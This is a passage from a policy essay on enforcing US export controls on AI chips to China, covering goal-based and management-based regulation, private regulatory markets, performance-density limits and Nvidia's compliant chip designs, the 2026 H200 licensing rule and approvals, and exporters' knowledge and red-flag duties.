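A required management system is vulnerable to people inside the company. One of the Super Micro defendants sat on the board, and a compliance team's plan gives little protection against a director who knows what the team will look for. A company can also write an impressive plan and ignore it. BIS would need staff who could tell whether a company was following its plan, and the National Academies warn that agencies may lack that expertise and that small companies may lack people who can write a serious plan. Most chip resellers are small. Coglianese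 and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* examines this approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and treats it as an alternative to prescribing technology or measuring results. The approach suits an exporter that knows its own sales channels better than BIS does, but approving the exporter's plan does not establish where any chip is.

Under a general duty, an evader's best response is to hide the diversion and make sure the responsible company has nothing worth seizing. The penalty also has to be very large. If a company gains *G* from diverting chips and the authorities catch it with probability *p*, a fine *F* makes diversion unprofitable on average only if *pF* is greater than *G*. If the authorities caught 25 percent of smugglers, in line with Epoch AI's median assumption, the fine would have to exceed four times the gain. If the extra profit were $10,000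 on each of the 10,000 chips, the fine would have to exceed $400 million, and a reseller with a rented office could go bankrupt instead of paying it. According to the National Academies, penalties after the event may not prevent harm, partly because bankruptcy limits liability and partly because companies tend to believe that an accident won't happen to them. The existing American duty is weaker than the one in the table because it has a knowledge standard.

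### When a goal can be enforced

The count and the general duty are both goals, but only the count gives an inspector something to check before the chips are gone. Decker says the case for a goal-based approach weakens when officials cannot monitor the result, or can do so only at prohibitive expense. For export controls, monitoring requires that officials be able to observe the result, measure it, attribute it to someone and learn of it in time to act.

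Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a regulator failing to observe the outcome it regulates. American law limited the cars' emissions and left the method to the manufacturer. The regulator tested cars in a laboratory, and software in the cars apparently detected the test equipment and cut emissions during the test. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, reports that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the legal limits implied. The deception came to light because a small non-profit organization paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. The judgment against Volkswagen was $14.7 billion. In an earlier, similar case, the Environmental Protection Agency sued makers of truck engines over their emissions in 1998. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*,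 by Coglianese and Nash, reports that the companies agreed to pay $83 million.

The dummy servers exploited the same weakness. Officials wanted to know about working chips but inspected labelled boxes, much as the laboratory test measured cars that were not on the road. An inspector could partly fix this by picking servers at random and making them run a calculation.

The wording of a goal affects how easily inspectors can check that it has been met. Checking directly that none of the 10,000 chips is in China would require an impractical search of the whole country, but inspectors can check that all 10,000 are in Malaysia by visiting one building. Finding them all there also shows that none is in China, since a chip cannot be in both places.

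To measure whether a company has met a goal, regulators need a clear point at which the goal counts as met. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop for regulators and academics, compares two ways of telling a railroad to control the vegetation beside its track. The railroad could have to stop the vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, or it could have to keep it at least three feet away. An inspector can check the distance with a tape measure, but whether the vegetation is a fire hazard is open to argument. Some goals are even harder to measure because officials can only predict whether a company will meet them. For example, nobody can observe how well a nuclear plant would resist a meltdown, so regulators rely on computer models.

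Measuring a result doesn't always show who is responsible for it. Coglianese and Nash distinguish standards for the quality of a body of water from limits on what a single factory discharges. If ten factories share a river, pollution in the river doesn't show which of them broke the law. Similarly, Epoch's estimate of smuggled computing power in China, even if it were exact, would give BIS no grounds to fine any particular seller. Missing chips at one data center, however, point to the company that runs it and the seller that supplied it.

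Finally, officials need to discover failures early enough to act on them. New Zealand adopted a goal-based building code in the early 1990s, and builders began using cheap methods whose durability was largely unknown. The walls leaked. By one estimate that Decker cites, the failure affected 42,000 homes and cost $11.3 billion. In 2004 the government introduced a more conservative regime that was still goal-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the episode. Chips can disappear much faster than a wall rots. The $510 million of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so an annual count could have missed the loss for most of a year. A fine at that point does not recover the servers, but discovering the loss early can stop the next delivery.

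These conditions favor *countable outputs*, results that an inspector can check by counting discrete things, such as chips in a data center or wafers leaving a chip plant. The inspector can see them and count them on any day, their number is definite, and a named company has custody of them. But counting 10,000 chips across more than a thousand servers takes time, and the result holds only for the day of the visit.

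A "no military use" requirement meets none of the conditions. The same chip can run a shopping website in the morning and simulate a missile in the afternoon, and an inspector in the room would see no difference. It is also unclear where military use begins. A Chinese company might train a general-purpose model for its customers, and the army might adopt it a year later. Even if American officials found out, they would struggle to say which chips had trained the model or who should have prevented it, and the model would already exist. A seller can promise "no military use" in a contract, and BIS can punish a seller who knew the promise was false, but BIS cannot check how the chips are used. This is a strong practical reason to control where chips go, even when the government's real worry is how they are used.

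Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the goal. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists the burden of proof among the features that distinguish one performance-based regulation from another. If the government must prove that Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China, their absence is only a reason to start investigating. But if the buyer must account for every chip it received, failing to explain where they are is itself a violation. Honest companies can break such a rule through bad record-keeping, so a fair version would give them time to find chips in storage and a way to write off broken ones.

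A countable goal can also draw attention away from whatever isn't counted. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese describes the American requirement that medicine bottles be hard for children to open. Manufacturers met it with bottles that adults also struggled to open, and some frustrated adults left them open. Regulators took years to add a test with adults. A license that counts only chips could likewise push Chinese demand from smuggling toward renting. That may be an improvement, because a government can cut off access to a rented chip but cannot recover a smuggled one. Still, counting chips can enforce a limit only on where they are, and limiting who uses them requires a separate rule.

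### Regulatory markets

BIS may not have the staff or the technical skill to do the counting itself. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, proposed that governments set the outcomes and leave the methods to private firms. Their proposal concerned the safety of AI products such as self-driving cars and drones, but the design also applies to export controls and resembles the 2026 proposal for private export auditors.

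In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Every carmaker must hire one but can choose which, and switch later. The private regulator decides how to supervise its clients. It might, for example, analyze data from the cars or require changes to their software. The government tests whether the outcomes are good enough and suspends or revokes the license of a regulator that falls short. Private regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency, because each must meet the government's outcomes to keep its license.

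BIS might require data centers to be able to account for at least 9,990 of every 10,000 of their chips at any time. One private regulator might station inspectors at the sites, and another might develop software that checks each chip remotely. If both met the requirement, data centers would choose the cheaper one. The hope is that private regulators would invest in better methods of checking, which a government agency on a fixed budget may never develop.

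The obvious objection is that companies would pay their own supervisors. A data center operator with something to hide would look for a lenient regulator, and regulators might compete for its business by checking less carefully. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge both this race to the bottom and the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Their main example is the credit rating agencies. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Orange County, California, had the highest possible rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. In 2008, whole classes of mortgage securities fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight.

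Clark and Hadfield reply that the rating agencies failed because the government did not regulate them. American law long shielded the agencies from lawsuits over bad ratings, and a 2006 act prohibited the securities regulator from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Two agencies dominated the market, and so many financial rules relied on their ratings that the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw its approval of them. A regulatory market would therefore need real tests of results, limits on market share and a government willing to revoke licenses. The government might also have less to do, because it would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. The private regulators would have a commercial reason to report a competitor that cheated.

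Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, after the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety certification to a unit inside Boeing whose staff answered to Boeing managers. Clark and Hadfield argue that an independent firm would not have had the same conflict of interest. That is plausible, but someone would still need to check the firm's work. In the wider delegation program, one government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff and reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

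Medical devices offer a more encouraging precedent. Under a program that became fully operational in 2017, a manufacturer hires one approved private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report. Officials sit in on some of the audits to check the auditors, and an auditor that captured one government would still face scrutiny from the other four. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711 in about a year and a half, though Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the program's effect. The auditors also largely check quality management rather than final outcomes.

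Judging private regulators by results prevents a race to the bottom only if the government can check those results itself. A lax regulator of self-driving cars would soon have a bad record because car accidents happen in public. Smuggling is secret, so a private regulator that never looks for diverted chips would report none missing, just like one that prevents every diversion, and it would be cheaper. BIS would have to recount the chips at a random sample of each firm's sites and make the penalty for a missed shortage severe enough to outweigh the gain from clients attracted by leniency.

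Competition among private regulators might also fail. Clark and Hadfield say that a market with only two or three regulated companies could not support several regulators. If chip designers had to hire a private regulator, Nvidia would be the largest client by far, and a regulator that got most of its income from Nvidia would be reluctant to offend it. Data centers are more numerous, so a regulator would depend less on any one client if the duty fell on them instead.

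But many of those data centers are abroad. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of how government incentives affect private regulators, assumes that a single government is powerful enough to make every AI company hire at least one private regulator. The United States has that power over its own companies, but its main leverage over a Malaysian data center is the supply of chips. BIS can make a private regulator's access to the site a condition of the license, and refuse the next shipment if the operator denies access. That threat weakens once the operator no longer wants to buy more chips, and it is weakest against a front company that never planned to place a second order.

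## Rules written as numbers: performance limits, quotas and required tests

Officials can apply a limit on chip performance by checking a chip's specifications before it goes on sale, without needing inspectors in countries such as Malaysia. The United States began with such limits and has since added quotas and compulsory laboratory tests. The limits have mostly held for the features they measured, but chip designers have adapted by improving other features.

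### How the law measures a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation*

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result, but the choice often makes little difference. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, which also gives a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Without the bit length in the formula, a seller could halve a chip's apparent power by quoting its 16-bit speed.

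If BIS limited only TPP, companies could get around the limit by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Four quarter-size H100s would each have a TPP of about 3,960, and a buyer could install them side by side. BIS therefore also uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with an advanced process. The H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4, and a quarter-size version would have the same density.

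BIS set the present limits in October 2023. A data center chip falls under entry 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP allowed by the top limit. A quarter of an H100 would pass the first row but fail the second. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt whatever their density, and these include many small processors in ordinary devices. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are also exempt if their TPP is under 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a version for China with about 4,700.

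### Chips designed to fit the limits

The 2022 rule used a different pair of tests. It covered only chips that reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, narrowly met both tests. Link speed mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

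The rule restricted only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia needed to change only one figure. Within about a month it was offering the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. It later did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both chips kept all the computing power of the originals. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) describes them as compliant alternatives designed for the Chinese market.

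| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Good engineers were able to work around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

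In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and added performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit closely within the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would have brought it under control at that TPP. The chip is as large as an H100 but has only 15 percent of its computing power. Since BIS no longer tested link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s.

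The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, and no limit covered memory speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters most once a model is in use, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each small piece of text it produces. When a 70-gigabyte model is answering one user, an H100 can read the whole model at most 48 times a second, and an H20 at most 57 times. The H20 could therefore be faster for this job, even though the H100 has almost seven times its TPP. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, and it is far better for training.

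Nvidia complied with the limits by designing chips to stay within them. It published the specifications, which BIS could read, and the chips went openly to the buyers named on the invoices, so this was not diversion. Nvidia had good commercial reasons to stay in the Chinese market, which supplied 13 percent of its revenue in 2024 and 24 percent of its rival AMD's.

The government was much slower to respond than Nvidia. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable Chinese AI, she would control it the next day. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20. In April 2025 it informed Nvidia directly that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speeds, needed a license. But a few months later the administration assured Nvidia and AMD that it would grant licenses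 for the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308.

The 2023 limits did force Nvidia to remove most of the H20's computing power, and a fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips as those chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, some 15 times that of the H20. But officials have to choose in advance which properties matter, and the most useful ones changed as companies began to use more of their computing power to run models. Rules are also easy to design around when officials set them at the level of a current product, as they did with the A100.

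### Quotas and small orders

A performance limit applies to one chip at a time, so a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Seven H20s together have slightly more TPP than one H100. A quota limits the total instead.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt at quotas. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners faced few restrictions, and countries under an arms embargo remained largely shut out. Every other country got a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that passed a security review could buy more under separate allowances. BIS set the caps in TPP, so a country that bought chips twice as powerful could buy only half as many.

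The caps were meant for countries that smugglers might use, but they also covered buyers nobody suspected of smuggling. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal on rebuilding.tech by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, cites Poland and Iceland as examples of partners that had faced no AI chip restrictions before.

BIS added an exception for small orders to spare universities and small companies the paperwork. It was called Low Processing Performance, but it didn't limit how fast each chip could be. A firm in a middle-tier country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, equal to about 1,700 H100s worth some $42.5 million. Because the exception had no national limit, thirty firms in one country could buy 1,700 chips each, for a total of 51,000, which is more than the whole country's quota.

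Burga expected this exception to be the weakest part of the rules, because anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. Thirty shells at $5,000 each would cost $150,000, while the chips would cost more than $1.2 billion. An honest seller would have had trouble noticing, since it sees only its own orders. To detect the scheme, someone would have had to combine every seller's records and find out which buyers had the same owner.

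He proposed cutting the annual allowance to 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, in countries where he thought diversion was likely, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Firms there could still receive the original amount if the chips had approved security features, such as a way to confirm their location. This would give chipmakers a reason to develop such features without an order from BIS.

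The known cases suggest that the lower limit would have hindered large schemes much more than small ones. Epoch AI's upper figure for the Super Micro scheme is 141,000 H100-equivalents. To import that many under the exception in one year, smugglers would have needed 83 firms at the original limit and 705 at the proposed one. The extra shell companies would still be cheap, but each would have to order, pay for and receive chips, and any of those steps might attract attention. The 400 A100s in the Florida case total about 2 million TPP, so one firm could have bought them all under either limit.

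BIS abandoned enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule two days before its main requirements were due to apply, so companies never had to comply and nobody found out how buyers would have behaved. BIS has since introduced narrower quantity-based rules, with a 12,000,000 TPP threshold for data centers that serve Chinese companies and a cap on direct sales to China.

### The conditions for selling to China

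On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent surcharge (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). The H200 is the H100 with faster and larger memory. According to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, it is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which agrees with the two chips' TPP figures.

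An exporter that meets the conditions in BIS's rule of January 15, 2026 gets case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, but it isn't guaranteed a license. The exporter can apply with only a promise to submit the required certification before shipping, so an approval doesn't show that every condition has already been met.

**Performance.** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing products again. The B200 exceeds both limits. Memory bandwidth was what had made the H20 attractive. The bandwidth limit counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't avoid it by moving the memory. Link speed isn't limited here, but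 the exporter must report it.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that this excludes designs made only for export. A new chip designed to fit this rule's limits, as the A800 and H20 were designed to fit earlier ones, would not qualify. Exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

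**Volume.** Total exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what US customers have received for use in the United States. Both amounts are measured in TPP, and the US amount includes all shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If US customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could export 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip with no US sales would have a quota of zero, which is a second obstacle to chips designed for China.

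The cap keeps China behind the United States in purchases of any one model, but it doesn't set a fixed total. The quota grows while Americans keep buying the chip and levels off once they move to a newer one. The quota also depends on the seller's account of who its American customers are. In Operation Gatekeeper, chips went to China through a company in Texas. If a seller recorded H200s sold to such a company as being for American use, every two of them would raise China's lawful quota by one.

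**American supply.** The exporter must show that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order and will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. BIS can check the first part fairly easily against an order book. For the second, it must judge what a plant in Taiwan would otherwise have made, and its main source of evidence is the exporter.

**Laboratory testing.** Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It may test a sample of its choice. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the work there. It can't have Chinese owners or a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale. The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, as companies would in the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed,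 but BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. A false result would also be easy to expose, because another laboratory could test chips from the same batch.

Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so the test means they have to enter the United States on their way to China. The detour is necessary because the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and direct shipments from third countries still face a presumption of denial. Bringing the chips into the country also lets the government collect its surcharge. A day before the rule took effect, the White House imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for many American uses.

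A proper laboratory test can identify a chip, so it would reveal an attempt to export B200s labeled as H200s. But the test happens before the chip ships to the buyer, so it can't establish who receives the chip, whether the buyer resells it, or who uses it over a network. None of the main diversion cases depended on a seller misstating a chip's performance to BIS. Tom's Hardware reports that the stop in the United States creates a logistics trail that customs and Commerce officials can check. That trail would be more useful if the laboratory had to record serial numbers for later inspectors, but the rule doesn't require this.

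**Customer screening.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List. It must describe the final recipient's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Unless BIS agrees, the recipient may not give the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose.

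These conditions cover risks that laboratory testing cannot, but they rely largely on information from the Chinese buyer. An exporter can describe a screening procedure without knowing whether anyone follows it. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but does not say how it would confirm what happens inside a Chinese data center. The rule therefore places its strictest numerical limits on the chip, which Nvidia and BIS already know nearly everything about, and its loosest requirements on the customer.

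### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, according to *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

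If all the approved chips were H200s, they would supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The volume cap would then require American customers to have received about 1.76 million H200s. The approvals also covered AMD chips, so these figures show only the rough scale.

All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Their presence on it shows that two government departments can reach different conclusions about whether a company is too close to the Chinese military. It doesn't show that BIS broke its own rule, which excludes "military end users" as the EAR define them and doesn't refer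 to the Pentagon's list. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales, a description that no court has tested.

Far fewer chips had arrived by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a *New York Times* figure that Mills cites. Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. If the figure is right, those H200s already counted as exported to China under US export law, which treats Hong Kong as part of China, and Beijing's import policy was keeping them from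 the mainland.

The case that raised the most doubt about BIS's reviews is that of New Matrix. Three *New York Times* journalists, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), first reported it in an article whose Turkish edition is titled *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi, Trump yönetiminden vizeyi alan Çinli şirketlerin*. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department had allowed New Matrix to build H200s into AI computers. The building at its registered address, in a new industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, was an empty gray shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company, which was 17 months old and had left few traces online.

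Chinese corporate records connected New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought the company might be a cover for others linked to the fund, but *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) says this is conjecture, not an official finding. The same article mentions an earlier *Times* report from September about a similar case at Maginfra, another approved company. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips have empty* also describes two approved companies whose addresses led to empty offices.

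An empty registered office doesn't prove diversion. New Matrix may have a workshop elsewhere, and nobody has reported any of its chips missing. Some later accounts call it a buyer of H200s, but the original account describes a company that would assemble them into computers, presumably for someone else. This affects which conditions applied, because the exporter has to describe security and screening at the final recipient, and a firm that only assembles the machines might not count as one. The link to the blacklisted fund might not have blocked the license either, because BIS has suspended its rule extending the Entity List to companies mostly owned by listed firms.

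Still, BIS had expected the new policy to bring only about 100 more applications a year, or two a week, which should have left time to look into each company. But reviewers may have been under pressure to move faster. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The *Times* reporters found the empty building by visiting the address, but the January rule does not require the exporter, the laboratory or BIS to make such a visit before a shipment leaves.

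## Duties to know the customer, and the penalties behind them

For most sales, American law forbids a chip seller to go ahead with "knowledge" that someone will divert the goods, and leaves the seller to decide how to find out. No rule requires the seller to visit the buyer's address, as the reporters did with New Matrix. The duty is goal-based, and the government backs it with fines and prison terms.

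### What counts as knowledge

The EAR have defined knowledge broadly since 1996. Under the full wording given in the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement, a company knows of a circumstance if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or has "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will occur. Officials can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided learning them. American anti-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents.

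Suppose a reseller in Singapore orders 500 servers. If it emails the seller that the servers are going to Shenzhen, the seller has actual knowledge. If it refuses to name a site and asks for delivery to a freight company near the Chinese border, a seller that ships anyway may have been aware of a high probability that the servers were going to China. A careless seller is harder to classify. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test to the definition of knowledge and replacing the words "high probability", but those words are still there.

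Not every violation requires knowledge. A company that exports a chip without a required license can owe a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. The knowledge standard matters most when the sale itself was lawful and a later owner broke the rules.

BIS has recently made fuller use of the definition. Its part of the $140 million Cadence settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know", and not only on what it actually knew (Carlson 2025, *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*).

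BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how exporters should handle "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination, user or use, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. A seller that sees no red flags can usually rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to "go behind" those statements. If there is a red flag, the seller must investigate, and it can ship if it finds a good explanation. Otherwise it should refuse the order or give BIS the facts, for example in a license application, and wait. A seller that ships without resolving the red flag risks being found to have had "knowledge" of the violation.

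BIS also forbids "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that would normally reach the company. For instance, a manager may not tell sales staff to stop customers from discussing where the goods are going. Such a policy doesn't protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. BIS can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company, so a salesperson's suspicion can create liability even if the compliance team never hears of it.

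### The red flags for AI chips

*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags specific to AI chips. BIS published it in May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Several red flags concern the buyer's identity, such as a company that has almost no online presence, gives a law office or virtual office as its address, or refuses to disclose where its parent company is based. Others concern the chips' destination, such as when nobody can say where they will be installed, or when the data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run them. It is also a red flag if a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

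Sellers can check whether a customer's data center has enough power for the chips it orders. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling. An order for 10,000 would need about 14 megawatts, and a data center with a 5-megawatt supply could run only about 3,600 of them. BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 7,000 H100s. This comparison could have given sellers reason to question Megaspeed early on. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of gaps between the data center capacity that Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported.

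Other red flags are much less informative. One covers any buyer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, which includes every honest cloud company founded since then. In a hypothetical example, a seller has 1,000 customers, 20 of which are fronts, and this flag applies to all the fronts and half the honest companies. That is 510 customers, 96 percent of them honest. If a second, unrelated flag applied to all the fronts but only 5 percent of honest companies, about 45 customers would have both flags, and nearly half of those would be fronts. The example shows why a single red flag requires a seller to ask questions rather than refuse the order.

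BIS also recommends that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It recommends getting a signed statement of the end use, and a written assurance from the data center that the user is authorized to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS calls a site visit or an independent audit "best practice". Skipping one of these steps isn't automatically a violation, but ignoring a red flag can be evidence of a "reason to know", according to Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

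### After a resale

Suppose a server builder sells 500 servers to a reseller, which names a data center in Malaysia and supplies a convincing certificate. The builder investigates and finds nothing wrong. Six months later the reseller sends the servers to China. Only the reseller has broken US law, because the builder did not know of the plan when it sold the servers and had no duty to track them afterward. A series of honest sales can end in diversion for which only the last seller is liable, and that seller may be a foreign shell company with few assets.

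Two red flags limit this protection. An order is suspicious if the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, especially for goods such as advanced chips, whose sellers would normally know who that is. So the builder cannot ship to a middleman without asking who will get the servers. A request for repairs or upgrades is also suspicious if the owner probably never had the license it needed. A company that services equipment it knows was diverted commits a separate violation. But neither red flag requires the builder to look for servers it has already sold.

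BIS suggests that customers promise to follow the EAR and pass the same obligations on to their own buyers. Such a promise gives the original seller a claim against its direct customer but little leverage over later buyers.

### Screening customers, and auditing the screening

Exporters mostly collect basic information about a customer, such as its name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose also collecting its registration number, its subsidiaries, the names of its directors and major shareholders, and the locations of its computing facilities. The exporter would identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) and check the names against the Entity List and other government lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can search corporate filings for these connections.

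A buyer's name may not show who controls it. If a company on the Entity List owns 60 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 70 percent of the buyer, the listed company's share of the buyer is only 42 percent (0.6 × 0.7). It can still control the buyer because each stake in the chain is a majority. A search that stops at the buyer's direct owner would find only the holding company. Screening software can also miss the listed company if its corporate records are incomplete or out of date.

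In September 2025 BIS required exporters that know a customer has a listed owner to determine how much of the customer that owner holds. BIS suspended this duty two months later, along with the wider rule on affiliates of listed companies.

Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits of exporters' customer screening. The exporter would submit a report from an accredited auditor or screening platform for every customer above a set size. BIS software would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records to find large customers that the exporter had left out, and officials would review the high-risk cases. A good audit can show that the exporter asked the right questions and followed up on red flags, but it doesn't prove that the customer's answers were true or that the chips stayed where they were delivered.

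Many existing audits of distributors are weaker than this. Huneke, Rademacher and Williams (2025), in *3rd-Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance*, describe audits that rely on questionnaires that the distributor fills in, or that only check that it has kept its forms. For the riskiest distributors, they recommend interviewing sales, accounting and logistics staff, reading emails and comparing sales records with compliance declarations. An accountant might know, for example, that somebody other than the named customer is paying the bills. The paper also cites a Senate inquiry that found some chip manufacturers did not routinely audit their distributors' export controls.

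A well-built front company can pass even a thorough review because much of what the auditor checks is real. Megaspeed had working data centers, and its business explained why it wanted AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn that sophisticated smugglers could set up or buy companies like this. They rate the effectiveness of enhanced screening, and of audits of that screening, as "medium", and that of checks on a customer's line of business as "low". These ratings are their judgments and don't come from tests. Screening before a sale also can't detect a customer that changes its plans afterwards.

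### Nvidia's due diligence

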